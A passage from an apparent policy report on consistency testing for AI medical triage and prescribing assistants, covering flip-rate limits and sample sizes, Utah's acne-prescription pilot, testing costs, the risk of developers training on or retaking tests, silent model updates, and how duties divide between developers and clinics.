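Smaller tests could support the same limits, but they would fail many good assistants. For the 2% limit, 149 messages are enough if none produces a flip. An assistant with a true flip rate of 1% would pass that test only 22% of the time, but it would pass the 1,000-message test 79% of the time. For the 0.5% limit, 598 emergencies are enough if none produces a flip. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test 55% of the time and the 1,300-emergency test 86% of the time.

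Finding 1,300 emergencies takes about 26,000 messages. The LLM and the assistant can process these automatically, and nurses need to read only the pairs in the final sample.

Two invented assistants show how the test works. The brackets give the 95% upper bound on each rate.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip | 9 (1.6%) | 6 (1.2%) |
| Any flip, second language | 11 (1.8%) | 10 (1.7%) |
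| Urgent to non-urgent | 1 (0.4%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Wrong after a changed fact | 6 (3.9%) | 7 (4.3%) |
| Result | pass | fail |

Assistant B flips less often overall, but it fails because five emergencies dropped to a lower level. The rate of such drops in the sample, 0.38%, is under the 0.5% limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%.

A limit of 0.5% still allows 125 missed emergencies a year among the 25,000 that these clinics receive. Assistant A would probably miss fewer, since one flip in 1,300 corresponds to about 19 a year. The clinics could lower the limit to 0.1%, or 25 a year, but they would then need to test the assistant on nearly 3,000 emergencies with no flips, or about 6,300 with two. Statistics can't determine which limit is right, but it would help to know how often nurses disagree about the level for the same message, because the assistant would replace their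 assessments.

### Where a test could fit in Utah's pilot

In Utah, a state-approved pilot lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on October 5, 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact through the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

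These stages include no consistency test, though Nolla may run its own. The physicians review what the AI decided from the information each patient gave, so they can catch a wrong treatment caused by a typo. But when the AI picks the right treatment, they can't tell from the review whether a slightly different description would have led to another one. The first 100 patients are also too few to reveal uncommon faults reliably.

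Utah could add a consistency condition without much extra work, because physicians already read these cases. The AI would process a corrected or reworded version of each patient's description without acting on it, and the physician would confirm that both versions mean the same thing. Four or fewer flips among the first 500 patients would show with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 2%, and weekly sampling could then begin. The test should also include facts that must change the answer. For example, if the list of treatments contains retinoids, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, adding "I am pregnant" should rule them out.

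How useful this requirement would be depends on the AI's inputs. Tick-box forms leave little room for typing errors, and lighting matters more than spelling if the decision rests on photographs. The wrong acne cream also usually does less harm than a missed heart attack, so the state could reasonably accept a higher flip rate than a triage service should.

### What the tests cost

The triage specification requires 3,600 pairs, which a nurse can check in 120 hours at two minutes per pair. Reading all 500,000 messages would take nearly 16,700 hours, so for this group of clinics, checking the pairs takes less than 1% as long as the work the assistant might take over.

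A single clinic with 5,000 messages a year would need more than five years to collect 1,300 emergencies. It could share a test with other clinics or rely on one that the developer runs. If neither is possible, it should have a nurse read every message, which would take 167 hours a year.

Frequent updates multiply the cost, so everyone has a reason to reuse pairs that nurses have already checked. Rerunning the test on those pairs takes only computing time.

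### Teaching to the test and false assurance

Reused pairs also make the test easier to game. A developer that has seen the messages can train its model on them, and the flip rate on those messages is then weak evidence about the flip rate on new ones. Training on typing errors in general is fine, since it may also help real patients. Clinics can keep the pairs secret and replace some of them for each test, though this takes more nursing time.

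Even if the test messages are secret, a developer can retake the test until its assistant passes by luck. An assistant exactly at a limit has up to a 5% chance of passing that part on each attempt. Over ten attempts with fresh messages, its chance of passing at least once is up to 40%. A requirement should therefore make developers report every attempt and choose their analysis beforehand. Brom and Weigang label the main claims of their audit to show which analyses they planned in advance and which they chose after seeing data. A test report could do the same.

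More seriously, staff may take a pass as proof that the assistant is right, even though it may miss the same emergency in both versions of a message. The nurses already reading the sample could also record the right level for each message, which would provide an accuracy figure for little extra work. A certificate listing the number of flips, the assistant's version and the date would be harder to misread than a label such as "consistency tested".

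The risk of false assurance is a reason to report results carefully, not to drop the test. Clinics already rely on published accuracy, which is even less useful for predicting how the software will handle a hurried message.

### Models that change without notice

A test result loses its value if the vendor replaces the model the next day. Many companies build their assistants on a model that another company hosts and updates, and they may know little about that model. Jev's maker, for example, has not published the model's architecture, size or training data, so a buyer can learn how an update affects flips only by testing.

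A contract can require a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. Article 25 of the AI Act gives some support for this. It requires a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. But the article doesn't set a notice period, and a small company may have little power to negotiate one with a large supplier.

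Clinics can also watch for changes themselves. Each morning, the software could send the same 200 old messages to the model and compare the levels with recorded ones. If the model varied between repeat runs as much as Tang and Zheng found Jev did, about 1.6 of the 200 levels would change on an average day. If changes occur independently, six or more would appear by chance only about twice a year. When six or more appear, the clinic could send all messages to nurses until the developer has explained the difference. This check would miss an update that affects only rare kinds of message.

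### Who should carry the duty

Existing rules place responsibility on different parties. The FDA's guidance addresses manufacturers, and the US bank guidance addresses banks, which often use other companies' models. Under the AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name (the provider) must make sure the system meets Article 15. Organizations that use the system have separate duties, such as monitoring how it works, and they take over the provider's duties if they substantially modify it.

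The strongest reason to put the main duty on the developer is that the developer controls the model and knows when it changes. One large test can also serve hundreds of clinics, most of which could never collect enough emergency cases on their own. If each clinic had to run the full test, small ones would probably skip it or sign a form they hadn't read.

But a developer can't test for every clinic's patients. Jev's accuracy promise, set on US English, failed in most other locales, and a clinic where many patients write in a second language or dictate their messages might see a similar difference. Some clinics also write their own prompts, and only the clinic can make sure a nurse is available when the software fails.

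The developer could sensibly run the full test on messages pooled from many clinics, while each clinic runs a smaller test on its own messages. The smaller test would only need to detect a local flip rate much higher than the developer's. A clinic could use 300 pairs, which take a nurse about ten hours, and raise an alarm if it found eight or more flips. An assistant with a true flip rate of 1% would trigger the alarm about 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would trigger it 98% of the time.
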